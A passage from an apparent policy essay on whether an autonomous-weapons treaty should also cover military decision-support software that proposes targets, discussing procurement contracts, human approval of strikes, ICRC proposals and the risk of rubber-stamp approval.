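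A minimum review time is easy to check in the software's logs, but the officer may spend the extra eight minutes looking at the same misleading label. He would also need the original video, a warning about flour and perhaps planted errors to test his checks. The rule would need an exception for incoming missiles, and armies would be tempted to stretch that exception. Armies keep the logs, so a foreign government or a court could verify compliance only if the army let someone see them.

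An army has the most influence over its suppliers before it signs a contract. SIPRI presented a different study, on military procurement, at a briefing that UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists among the expert group's side events. The event's description identifies procurement as the phase when armies carry out legal reviews and specify how people and machines will interact. A contract for the headquarters software could require the supplier to disclose known faults, report every change to the threshold and build a display that shows the original video first. These terms would partly answer Johns's objection that lawyers neglect the commercial law behind these systems. Governments could adopt them without an agreement in Geneva, but a government that values speed above everything will write its contracts to favour it.

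### A narrow treaty or a wide one

Recent negotiations support the case for keeping decision-support software out of the treaty. The expert group met formally for thirty days over three years, and in its last week it was still arguing about the order of three words. Several powerful armies already use software that proposes targets, so covering it in the treaty would give their governments another reason to block consensus. Human Rights Watch (2026) urged states to adopt the draft as it stood or in a stronger form, and warned that anything less would undo the progress of twelve years of discussion.

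Widening the subject also makes it harder to define. Hepworth and colleagues observe that software that only displays the battlefield may influence a commander's decisions, but so may every piece of information she reads. A treaty on everything that influences a decision to attack would have to include maps and weather reports. Drafters could avoid this by covering only software that nominates particular people or objects for attack, or ranks them. This would cover the headquarters software but not weather reports, though there would be disputes about programs that only highlight unusual movements.

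The argument for a wider treaty is that even a much stronger treaty on autonomous weapons would not change how officers at headquarters approve targets. The ICRC wants the September elements to ban autonomous weapons that target people and to restrict the rest to objects that are military by nature, such as tanks and warships. To illustrate the problem with other objects, it gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers for a while but returns to civilian use before the strike. Under the second rule, an autonomous drone could not attack a civilian lorry, even one full of shells, because the lorry would be a military objective only through its use. The officer could still approve a strike on the same lorry after two minutes. Similarly, a ban on autonomous weapons that target people would not affect a list like Lavender's, as long as a person approved each name. In March 2026 a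 Reuters report in ThePrint noted growing concern about AI-assisted semi-autonomous weapons in Ukraine, Sudan and Gaza.

A narrow treaty might also make this problem worse. If autonomous weapons face strict rules and strikes approved by a person don't, an army has a reason to add an officer who approves everything. The chair's reading of the definition reduces that incentive for systems that could fire without the officer's approval, but not for systems built so that they can't. No such treaty exists, so there is no evidence yet of how armies would respond. If suppliers began to advertise an approval button as a way to avoid the rules, that would be a sign that the incentive was having an effect.

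Postponing the treaty until it covers decision-support software would be a poor answer to this risk. The drone searching the wood needs rules even if the software at headquarters has none, and a country can begin legal reviews, contracts and limits on approvals without waiting for others. But the drafters could add a sentence to the treaty stating that a person's approval does not by itself show that an attack was lawful or that anyone exercised adequate judgement. Article 57 already implies this, so governments that insist existing law is sufficient would find the sentence awkward to oppose.
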